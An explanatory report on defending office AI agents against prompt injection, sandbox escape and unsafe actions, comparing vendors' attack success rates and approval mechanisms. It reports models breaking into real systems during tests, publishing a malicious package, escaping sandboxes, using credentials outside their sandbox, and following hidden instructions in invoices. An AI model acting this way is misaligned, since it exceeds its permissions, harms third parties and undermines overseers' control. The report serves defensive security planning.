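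The 157 skills confirmed as malicious are only 0.16% of those collected. The researchers used an automated scan to pick out suspicious skills, then ran those skills with fake passwords and watched what they did. This is stronger evidence of malice than a scan alone, but it misses any malicious skill the scan didn't flag, so the figure is a minimum.

Pandey and colleagues chose skills to run without first screening them for signs of danger. They deliberately sampled the middle of the popularity range on two marketplaces, so their percentages don't describe either marketplace as a whole. They used a language model to assess, from each skill's files, what the skill could do and whether it seemed malicious. This assessment found evidence that half the skills could run system commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access credentials.

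The researchers also checked for malicious skills that the model had missed. They drew 140 at random from those it had judged harmless, read every file, and found none. If a share p of the "harmless" skills were really malicious, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)¹⁴⁰

This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 2.1%, so the researchers can be fairly confident that the model missed no more than about 2.1%. They haven't published the false-positive rate, and some of the skills judged a threat may be harmless.

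For an administrator, the figures on capability are more useful than those on intent, because an injected instruction can do more harm through a well-meant skill that can run commands and read passwords. Excluding skills that contain scripts wouldn't solve this, since a document can tell the agent to write and run the command itself. The 31,132 skills in the earlier study came with only 3,574 scripts, yet half of the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined could run commands.

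### Reviewing, signing and pinning

Marketplaces scan skills, but their warnings are hard to use. ClawHub, the main public registry for skills, checks each one after publication with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and a language model. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that ClawHub marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Users are likely to ignore warnings that appear on nearly half of a marketplace's skills.

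Some warning signs are also common in legitimate software. Pandey and colleagues looked for installers that download a script and run it immediately, but Hudson's talk shows Notion's own command-line tool being installed that way.

A company is safer if someone reads the whole folder, including the scripts and the packages they download, before anyone installs it. The approval should cover only the version reviewed, because authors often revise skills in place. Pinning a version means recording which files the company approved, usually with a hash, a short code calculated from their contents. If the author changes a line, the hash no longer matches and the new version needs another review. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to check for updates.

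A digital signature shows who published a file and whether anyone else has altered it since, but it does not reveal a mistake or a malicious change by the publisher. Signing is therefore most useful together with a list of publishers the company trusts.

Notion's skills library keeps everyone on the latest version, which works against pinning. Anyone who can edit a shared skill can change how colleagues' agents behave, so the finance team should restrict editing to the people who would review the skill. Skills exported to other agents are more like pinned copies. When the original changes, Notion marks the exported skill, and the user then downloads the new version. The export includes "approved supporting files", but Notion does not explain in its release notes who approves them or on what basis.

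### The cost of a wrong network setting

Safety reviews need to check the environment as well as the code. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, in records that the first search had missed. In September it reported that an expanded search of about 481 million records had found no others as serious.

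Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations in which models were supposed to find hidden information on a fictional network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the environments, built by an outside testing company, were connected to the internet. The paper attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company, neither of which had noticed the connection.

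In one case, a model reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One exposed credentials that gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not detected anything.

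Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it placed more blame on the models, which had ignored or misread evidence that the systems were real. It still believes the cases would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

An invoice agent is very unlikely to behave this way, because the models in these tests had been told to break into something and ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. But the network mistake could happen in any office. Someone wrote that the internet was off, and for months nobody checked. The fourth case dated from January. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, similar to the 24 hours Notion allows its agents.

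Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now expects testers to confirm the network settings before every test, keep keys outside the environment and monitor the run as it happens. It also wants prompts to tell the model not to use the internet, for example, rather than claim that there is no internet access, because a false claim would give the model a wrong idea of its environment.

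A company that supplies its own environment can automate the network check. Before the agent starts, a script requests a page that should be blocked and cancels the run if the page loads. The check has to run after setup because many products deliberately leave the network open until then.

### How OpenAI isolates its own agents

A correctly configured sandbox can still have a flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and reach systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes moving the company's research models into offline environments with several layers of isolation. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack those layers, and they found weaknesses including escapes from hardened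 virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

OpenAI gives its everyday agents slightly more freedom so that they can do useful work. OpenAI (2026) described in May how its staff use the coding agent Codex. A sandbox determines where Codex can write files and whether it can reach the network. Codex can visit expected sites, but a few sites are always blocked and unfamiliar ones require approval. Web searches return only pages that OpenAI has already cached. The operating system's protected store holds the sign-in credentials, and Codex works only with accounts in OpenAI's own workspace.

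Users can change some of these settings, but administrators can make others compulsory. In OpenAI's example, a user can add a folder where Codex may write but can't turn off the sandbox. Compulsory limits like this prevent the problem Anthropic's cloud environments had, where users could choose an environment with wider access than their administrator intended.

OpenAI also records the user's request, each approval, each tool's result and every connection the network filter allowed or blocked. An ordinary security log might show only that a program contacted an unfamiliar server. With the fuller record, an investigator can see whether the user asked for that connection or the agent decided to make it after reading a document. Another AI agent examines the records first and passes its analysis to the security team.

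Some agents at OpenAI run continuously, even after a task ends. They resemble OpenClaw, an assistant that can run on a personal laptop or serve a whole team. OpenAI combines the Codex sandbox with an identity for each agent, automatic review of its actions, monitoring, and trusted services that control the agent. OpenClaw supports a similar separation between a trusted gateway and the place where untrusted work runs, but unless a company turns on its sandbox, the agent runs continuously without one.

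Notion already provides part of this for Workers by logging every run for developers to read. The finance team would benefit most from a setting that let an administrator list the network destinations each Worker may contact. The totals script would have an empty list, and the Worker that checks invoices could contact only the accounting system.

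## Does a stronger model make the agent safer?

A network list blocks a forbidden request whichever model the agent uses, but the model determines how often a hidden instruction in an invoice leads to such a request. The model matters most for harmful actions that the agent's permissions allow, such as marking a fake supplier as registered, because no network list will stop them.

### Notion's warning and model controls

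Notion's users choose a model from a menu that rates each one for speed, intelligence and cost. Notion warns that smaller models "may be more vulnerable to prompt injection". It reasons that models with more parameters, the internal numbers a model learns in training, tend to do better on complex tasks, including telling legitimate instructions from malicious ones. It suggests a larger model for work that involves sensitive data or outside content, and the invoice agent handles both.

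On Business and Enterprise plans, workspace owners can enforce this advice by choosing which models are available to personal agents and, separately, to Custom Agents. They can also set a default model for Custom Agents. An owner could keep small models for employees tidying their own notes and remove them from agents that read strangers' email unattended.

Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models available in Notion, stays off until an administrator enables it, because Anthropic may store prompts and responses for a time. Notion says this does not happen with its other models. A finance team that chose Fable 5 for its resistance to attack would have to accept that Anthropic might keep copies of the team's invoices. Heavy use can also take a workspace over a fair-use limit, which makes some models, including Fable 5, unavailable until access resets six hours later. Notion does not explain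 whether an agent set to one of those models then waits, fails or continues on a weaker one.

### Attack success rates for browsers and desktops

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for models of several sizes, so its results are a good test of Notion's claim. It doesn't publish parameter counts, but Haiku is its small, cheap model, Opus is a large one, and Sonnet is in between.

Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic tested four models as browser agents. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and adapted them as it went. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Each figure is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

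| Model | No added safeguards | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Opus, the largest model, did best in every column, as Notion would expect. But without added safeguards, Haiku, the smallest, did slightly better than both Sonnets, though this may be partly chance. Sonnet 4.5 was no more resistant than the older Sonnet 4. The improved safeguards made much more difference than the choice of model. Haiku with them let through 2.4% of attacks, compared with 8.0% for Opus without them.

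Newer models have done much better in browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate p could still be as high as 2.3%, where the chance of seeing no successes, (1 − p)¹²⁹, falls to 5%. The sample isn't random, though, because Anthropic chose the scenarios, and real attackers will try things it did not think of.

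Anthropic's later models have continued to do well on prompt-injection tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which was released three weeks later, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

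Attacks succeed more often when the agent operates a graphical desktop by clicking and typing. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. On a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two figures match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios, and the exact percentages may not mean much. However, the difference between the coding environment and the desktop is too large to attribute to a small sample.

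A model's attack success rate in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another. Notion's help pages give no attack success rates for its agents, with or without their new computer.

### Size, capability or training?

Gray Swan, a security company, ran two large public competitions in which people attacked models from several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier one, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The paper reports little correlation between a model's robustness and its size, its capability or the amount of computing it used to reason before answering.

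In the later competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They had to hide an instruction in content the agent read, get the agent to do something harmful, and keep any sign of this out of its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that every model failed at least sometimes. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large and capable model. Robustness was again only weakly related to capability.

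The developer seems to matter more than the model's strength. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. Attackers who had 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 63% of the time, while rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. These were all leading models from the same few months, so a large gap in general ability is unlikely to explain the difference. Anthropic published these results about its own model, so they call for some caution, but the public competition also put Opus 4.5 first.

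Separating the effect of model size from that of security training would require training models of several sizes, each with and without the same training against injection. The published results allow only rougher comparisons. The most useful one involves Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026 and which is far less capable than the company's larger models. In a test of multi-stage hacking, a pre-release version completed 3.3% of the challenges, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Yet Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Haiku's resistance to adaptive attackers largely matched that of Anthropic's leading models in coding and computer use. A small model can evidently learn to resist injection without matching a large model's other abilities.

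A larger model may still help. Pogorelec adds that Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 both beat Haiku 5.5 on a Gray Swan test, where Haiku's remaining weakness was mostly in graphical computer use. An office agent works this way when a supplier's site offers only a web page.

Progress within a single model tier also suggests that training matters. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with Haiku, because Opus 5 was also more capable than Opus 4.8.

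The competition results give little support to Notion's claim that better models are harder to hijack, or to Lan and colleagues' suggestion that they might be easier to hijack. Notion's rule is a fair guide for choosing between two current models from one developer, but a poor one for choosing between developers or between an old large model and a new small one. For those choices, an administrator needs test results from a setting similar to the one where the agent will work.

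Resistance to injection also doesn't guarantee other kinds of caution. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users least often of the models Anthropic compared when it released Opus 5.5. In computer-use tests, Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of such requests, more than Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. That could matter in a finance team, where a colleague might tell the agent that the director has already approved a change.

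### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

The invoice mailbox accepts messages from anyone, and an attacker whose first invoice fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping that total risk below 1% would require a success rate of about 1 in 10,000 per attempt.

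Real attempts are not independent. The table compares some measured results with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt.

| Test | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (4.7% for one attempt) | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards (17.8% for one attempt) | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

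The formula overestimates the risk in all three rows. The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who is stuck in one of the 99 can try forever without success. More generally, if p varies from one scenario to another and E stands for the average over scenarios, then

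E[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])ⁿ

so a calculation based on the average rate gives an upper limit, as long as p stays the same from one attempt to the next in each scenario.

The value of p often rises over time, because an attacker who can see how an agent responded can improve the next attempt. An attacker who emails invoices may see very little of the response, but could learn a lot by practising on their own copy of the product with the same model. Companies also share the risk. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. An attacker who finds one that works on an invoice agent can send it to every company with a similar agent, and those companies' failures will then happen at around the same time.

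For these reasons, a published rate is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many attacks will succeed in an office. The team can also reduce the number of attempts that reach the agent, for example by having software hold invoices from unknown senders until someone has looked at them. An invoice sent from a real supplier's hacked email account would still get through.

### Cheaper models in front of strangers' text

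Large models cost more to run, and Notion encourages customers to save money in ways that conflict with its own security advice. It recommends its model router, Auto, as the default for Custom Agents. Auto selects a model by "balancing quality, speed, and cost" and changes its approach if it gets stuck. Notion reports that Auto's results on more than 20 common tasks were similar to those of Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra, at about 90% lower average cost.

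Notion does not mention prompt injection in its description of how Auto chooses a model. The choice might depend on whether a task involves outside content, but Notion has not documented this. The comparison with Opus 5.5 doesn't show whether Auto's choices are safe either, because a cheap model can do equally well on ordinary tasks and still be much easier to hijack. Only a test that included attacks would show the difference. Notion also doesn't state whether Auto is restricted to the models that a workspace's owners have allowed.

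A router can also choose too weak a model, because a task's difficulty has nothing to do with how dangerous the document is. Adding up an invoice and checking an address looks simple, so a router may pick a light model on grounds of quality and cost, even if the invoice is dangerous.

Notion similarly suggests that when agents hand work to one another, a stronger model should plan and check the work, and "faster, lighter models" should run the focused sub-agents. In the finance team's case, the focused sub-agent is the one that searches the web, so the lightest model would read pages that strangers control. The search agent cannot open the supplier database, which limits the harm, but if hijacked it could still falsely report that a fake company exists.

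Notion also suggests running most of a workflow on a light model that calls a stronger agent for the harder parts. This works well for difficult calculations but poorly against deception, because a light model that has mistaken an injected instruction for a normal part of the job is unlikely to call the stronger agent.

The simplest remedy is to give the invoice agent and the search agent each a fixed model that resists injection well, and leave Auto for agents that read only the company's own pages. If Notion's cost figures held for this work, a fixed leading model would cost about ten times as much as Auto. The gap may narrow, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Where Notion offers it, a recent small model such as Haiku 5.5 could be a reasonable compromise, particularly for agents that read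 text rather than operate a desktop. Teams that keep Auto can check which models it used in each agent's Activity and Insights tabs.

### Safeguards that come with the model

Two agents that use the same model can have different protections. The improved safeguards in Anthropic's browser test were added on top of the models, so a customer who uses the same model through another company's product may not get them. Most of the safety tests on Haiku 5.5 also left out the extra protections Anthropic uses in its own products. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters, but Fable has stricter safeguards around biology and hacking.

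Changing the model can also remove protections that the surrounding software provides. Google's documentation for its computer-use tool lists two safety features for Gemini 3 models that it does not list for the older Gemini 2.5. One scans screenshots for hidden instructions if the developer turns it on, and the other lets developers adjust the safety rules for different kinds of action. A developer who went back to Gemini 2.5 might lose both.

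Microsoft publishes a table of which Copilot Studio models support human supervision, a preview feature that lets an agent ask a designated person for confirmation or missing information. The March 2026 version listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two OpenAI models, one of them already retired, and all three supported the feature. Switching between the two active models would therefore not have removed the safeguard. But Microsoft tracks support model by model, so an administrator can't assume that a newly added model has it. It is worth checking support again whenever someone changes the model, which is hard to do when a router switches models automatically.

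### Reaching outside the sandbox

A model can also cross a boundary without any attacker, to reach something that would help it finish its task. Claude models did this on real systems in the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026. Anthropic now measures this tendency with an evaluation called Siren, in which models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes with something useful left outside (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

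The models differed much more in what they did next. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often three models used credentials or files from outside a weakened test sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The two newer models' rates are much lower than a fifth, probably because these rates include only what a model used, not every time it reached outside. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that recent models went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones.

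Greater ability did not make the newer models worse in this respect. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor at finding software flaws and less likely to escape its sandbox. But Mythos 5 was among the strongest models of its time and had the worst rate of the three, so its ability did not make it safe either. Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

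Outside tests, such behaviour seems to be rare. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. In each case, the model was trying to complete the user's task. Although this rate is low, an agent that works for 24 hours can produce a great many responses.

Suppose the invoice agent can't open a supplier's portal because it isn't signed in, and a colleague has left the portal's password in a file on the same machine. An agent that prioritizes finishing the job might use it. A more capable model is better at finding such a file and can do more with what it finds, so O'Rahilly and Kaviani expect the problem to matter more as models improve.

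They tested several remedies that don't require a different model. Developers can describe the sandbox and its rules to the model, give it a way to report any gap it finds, and have software check each action before it runs. The most effective combination cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by 96%, which would bring a rate of 25% down to 1%. The finance team should remove the password. It can also apply the first remedy itself by listing in the agent's instructions the accounts and files the agent may use, and telling it to stop and report when those aren't enough.

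## When does a person or a second model have to approve an action?

Telling an agent to stop and report helps only if somebody reads the report and answers it. Office products also have confirmations, which pause the agent until a person approves an action. Products differ in what that person sees and in whether fixed software or the model itself decides when to pause. In several products, a second model can now give the approval instead.

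### What a person approves

Notion's personal agent has a Plan mode, which the user has to switch on. The agent asks a few questions, such as which database to treat as correct, and then writes a page with the goal, the steps, the pages it will change and any risks. According to Notion, it makes no edits until the user approves the plan. This suits a job like correcting 300 supplier addresses, because a misunderstanding is easy to fix before any row has changed. But the user approves only the plan, and Notion's help page describes no later check that the edits match it.

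With suggested edits, the agent drafts changes without altering the page. The user then reviews them from top to bottom and approves each one. Notion recommends this for line-by-line work such as correcting grammar. Someone checking a supplier's new address this way would still need to know where the agent found it.

A confirmation usually covers one action. Notion's personal agent asks before it sends an email through Gmail. When a Custom Agent pauses before changing something in a connected service, the prompt shows the action the agent is about to take, according to Notion's *MCP connections for Custom Agents*. Claude Cowork always asks before it permanently deletes a file.

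People can also approve a whole class of actions in advance. In Notion, whoever set up an MCP connection can switch a tool from "Always ask" to "Run automatically". The broader "Always allow" setting permanently approves every tool from the connected server, so a single choice could cover both looking up an invoice and paying it. Notion's *Connect Custom Agents to your tool stack with MCP integrations* recommends leaving tools that make changes on "Always ask" during testing, then switching them over one at a time.

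Claude Cowork applies one approval setting to the whole task. The user can approve actions manually, have a model screen them, or skip all approvals, which leaves only the rule on deletion as a check. Anthropic recommends manual approval for tasks that involve sensitive accounts or unfamiliar tools, or where a mistake would be hard to undo. When Cowork operates the user's own screen, however, it asks for permission once for each application and lacks the permission checks that apply to its other tools. A link it clicks in an approved application opens even if it leads to an application the user has not approved.

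A confirmation also doesn't show that the person who gave it had the authority to approve the action. Anyone who can chat with a Notion Custom Agent can approve its changes in connected services, including services they cannot open themselves. If the finance team gave a junior buyer access to an agent that could edit the accounting system, the buyer could both request a change and approve it.

### Microsoft's human supervision

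In Copilot Studio's human supervision feature, the model that operates the computer decides when to request help. The agent's builder names one or more reviewers. The agent may pause if it detects a missing value, an ambiguous task, or instructions that look malicious.

The reviewer receives an email with the names of the agent and the tool, a link to the run, a deadline and the agent's question. They type "Yes" or "No" into a text box to confirm or refuse the action. If nobody answers by the deadline, the run stops without taking the action, but this doesn't undo earlier steps, so the agent may leave a record half updated.

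Microsoft warns customers not to treat this feature as a fail-safe, because the requests come from "probabilistic AI model behavior". The agent may continue when a person would have wanted it to pause, or pause unnecessarily. In an FAQ heading, Microsoft also describes the feature as "Not a custom-rules enforcement mechanism".

Suppose the finance team instructs such an agent to get approval before it changes a supplier's address. The model has to retain that instruction, identify that the next click would save a new address, and then request approval. No software outside the model checks whether it did. Microsoft therefore advises customers to add controls that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as allowlists and accounts with limited permissions.

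The model may also request information it shouldn't have, and Microsoft tells reviewers never to reply with passwords or card numbers, partly because the company's logs may keep the answer. Customers can discourage pauses without meaning to. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* includes sample invoice-processing instructions to submit the form, "no confirmation needed". That wording makes sense in a demonstration, but a finance team might copy it.

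Microsoft has also announced a stricter control. Its roadmap entry *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes an approval switch for each tool, planned for general release in September. When the agent calls a tool with the switch on, the software pauses and shows what the agent intends to do. A person can approve that call, approve the tool for the session, or refuse. Microsoft calls this a "deterministic guardrail" because the pause doesn't depend on the agent's instructions.

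This approval step should work well for a tool that sends emails. It fits computer use less well, because Copilot Studio treats computer use as a single tool. One approval, given before anyone knew what the clicks would be, would presumably cover a whole series of them.

### Reviewers who lack the context

Microsoft ties the record of each run to the user who started it. It warns that if the builder names someone else as the reviewer, that person probably can't see what the agent has been doing and so can't properly judge the request. In the January 2026 version, Microsoft emailed every listed reviewer, but only the person who had started the run could open the details.

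By May, Microsoft had changed who receives the requests. They now go only to the builder of the computer-use tool, who can also see the detailed logs, unless the tool uses end-user credentials. In that case, they go to the person who set up the connection, if that person is on the list of reviewers. The reviewer has the record but may not know enough to interpret it. For example, an IT specialist who built an invoice agent could follow every click without knowing whether Harlow Paper has moved.

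AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that a review request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run. For the invoice agent, the request would show the old and new values next to the invoice and the register page. The agent's reasoning is the least useful of these items, because an agent that has misread an invoice will base its explanation on the misreading.

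When an agent starts automatically, there may be nobody available to approve its actions. *User confirmation*, a page in Workato's workflow product documentation, tells customers not to use steps that need confirmation in these runs, because the steps won't execute. Notion's help page doesn't explain how long an unattended agent waits for an answer. A builder who repeatedly finds the agent stuck has a good reason to choose "Run automatically", but that setting removes the approval check from unattended runs.

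Anthropic advises Cowork users not to schedule tasks that send messages, make purchases or do other things that are hard to reverse. AWS suggests sending an unanswered approval request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, and watching for growing queues. Liu told Anthropic that Notion's customers can start 30 or 40 jobs at once, which Notion then routes to the right people for approval. Queues could easily build up there, because if each job needed ten approvals, those people would face 300 or 400 decisions.

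The finance team can avoid most of this by separating the proposal from the change. The invoice agent would write its finding in a "proposed status" column, with a link to the register page, and Notion's column permissions would no longer let it edit the official status. Someone in finance would go through the proposals each morning and update the official column, without the agent having to wait. Notion's guide recommends a similar pattern for riskier actions, except that the agent makes the final change after a person has approved the draft.

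### How carefully people read the requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, though a rejection may often just be a request for a different approach.

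In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts.

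The testers were not working on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. People protecting their own files might be more careful. A finance clerk approving a supplier's status also faces a different decision from a programmer approving a command. Still, the drop over a session is consistent with repeated prompts wearing down attention.

Some users also remove approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes without approval.

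Sandboxing reduces the number of approval prompts because the agent doesn't need to ask about actions that can't reach anything important. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them (about 93%), which ran without approval, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone. An office agent might benefit less, because its important actions, such as updating a shared database or filling in a website's form, happen outside its own machine.

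### A second model as the reviewer

OpenAI had another model review the remaining 720 actions. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without review. A separate model checks every other proposed action against the user's request and more than twenty rules, which cover matters such as deleting data or sending it outside the company. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reasons about them. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. OpenAI's reviewer also receives documents and other tool results, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

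Auto mode hands control back to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In an unattended run, it ends the process instead.

Cursor's reviewer, Auto-review, can open files before deciding. This lets it read a script before the agent runs it, since the command alone doesn't show what the script does. Cursor writes in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it chose a small model for speed, but found that a model with too little reasoning ability could take longer and still decide badly. Cursor built part of its test set from about 12 hours of staff sessions, which it reduced to 6,122 labelled actions.

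Notion has not documented how its "Review for me" mode works or how often it is wrong, so the error rates below come from coding agents.

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions by Anthropic staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Claude Code, commands from the experiment with testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
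| Claude Code, outside test with vague requests | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Codex, artificial cases of an agent exceeding its task | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The last figure for Codex is not strictly a false-alarm rate, since users may have approved some requests that deserved refusal.

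The much worse results in the fourth row come from researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes their 128 scenarios, built from jobs such as cancelling a task or cleaning up old files. The researchers varied how specific the request was, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the job was.

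This kind of reviewer is probably weakest on vague requests. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### What the error rates mean in practice

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous, m the share of those that the reviewer misses, and f the share of harmless actions that it blocks. The share of blocked actions that are really dangerous is then

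d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The figure of 20 is invented, since nobody has published a real one for office agents. The table compares Anthropic's rates from real work with those from the outside test.

| Result | Anthropic's rates | Outside test's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 17 | 4 |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 3 | 16 |
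| Harmless actions blocked | 40 | 1,976 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 29% | 0.2% |

Even at Anthropic's rates, about seven in ten blocks are false alarms. That is tolerable if the agent can try another way, but it matters more if each block goes to a person, who will learn that blocks are usually mistakes. However, that person would see 57 requests instead of 10,000. Someone who read all 10,000 and caught dangerous actions at the testers' rate would stop about 3 of the 20.

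False alarms can also end a long run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an unattended agent would reach auto mode's limit of twenty blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions on average.

### The case for automatic review, and the objection

The main argument for a second model is that it doesn't become less effective during long sessions. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and its rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only 6 that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

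With automatic review, Claude also works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode's safety, because users chose their own mode and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

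Anthropic also commissioned a test of 720 prompt injection attempts per model, and none succeeded against its current models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because on average only 0.09% succeeded without it. A reviewer had a clearer effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with the version of Auto-review then available.

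The reviewing model can also make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and don't expect systems of this kind to become one. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intention is unclear or when it has too little information about the environment. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

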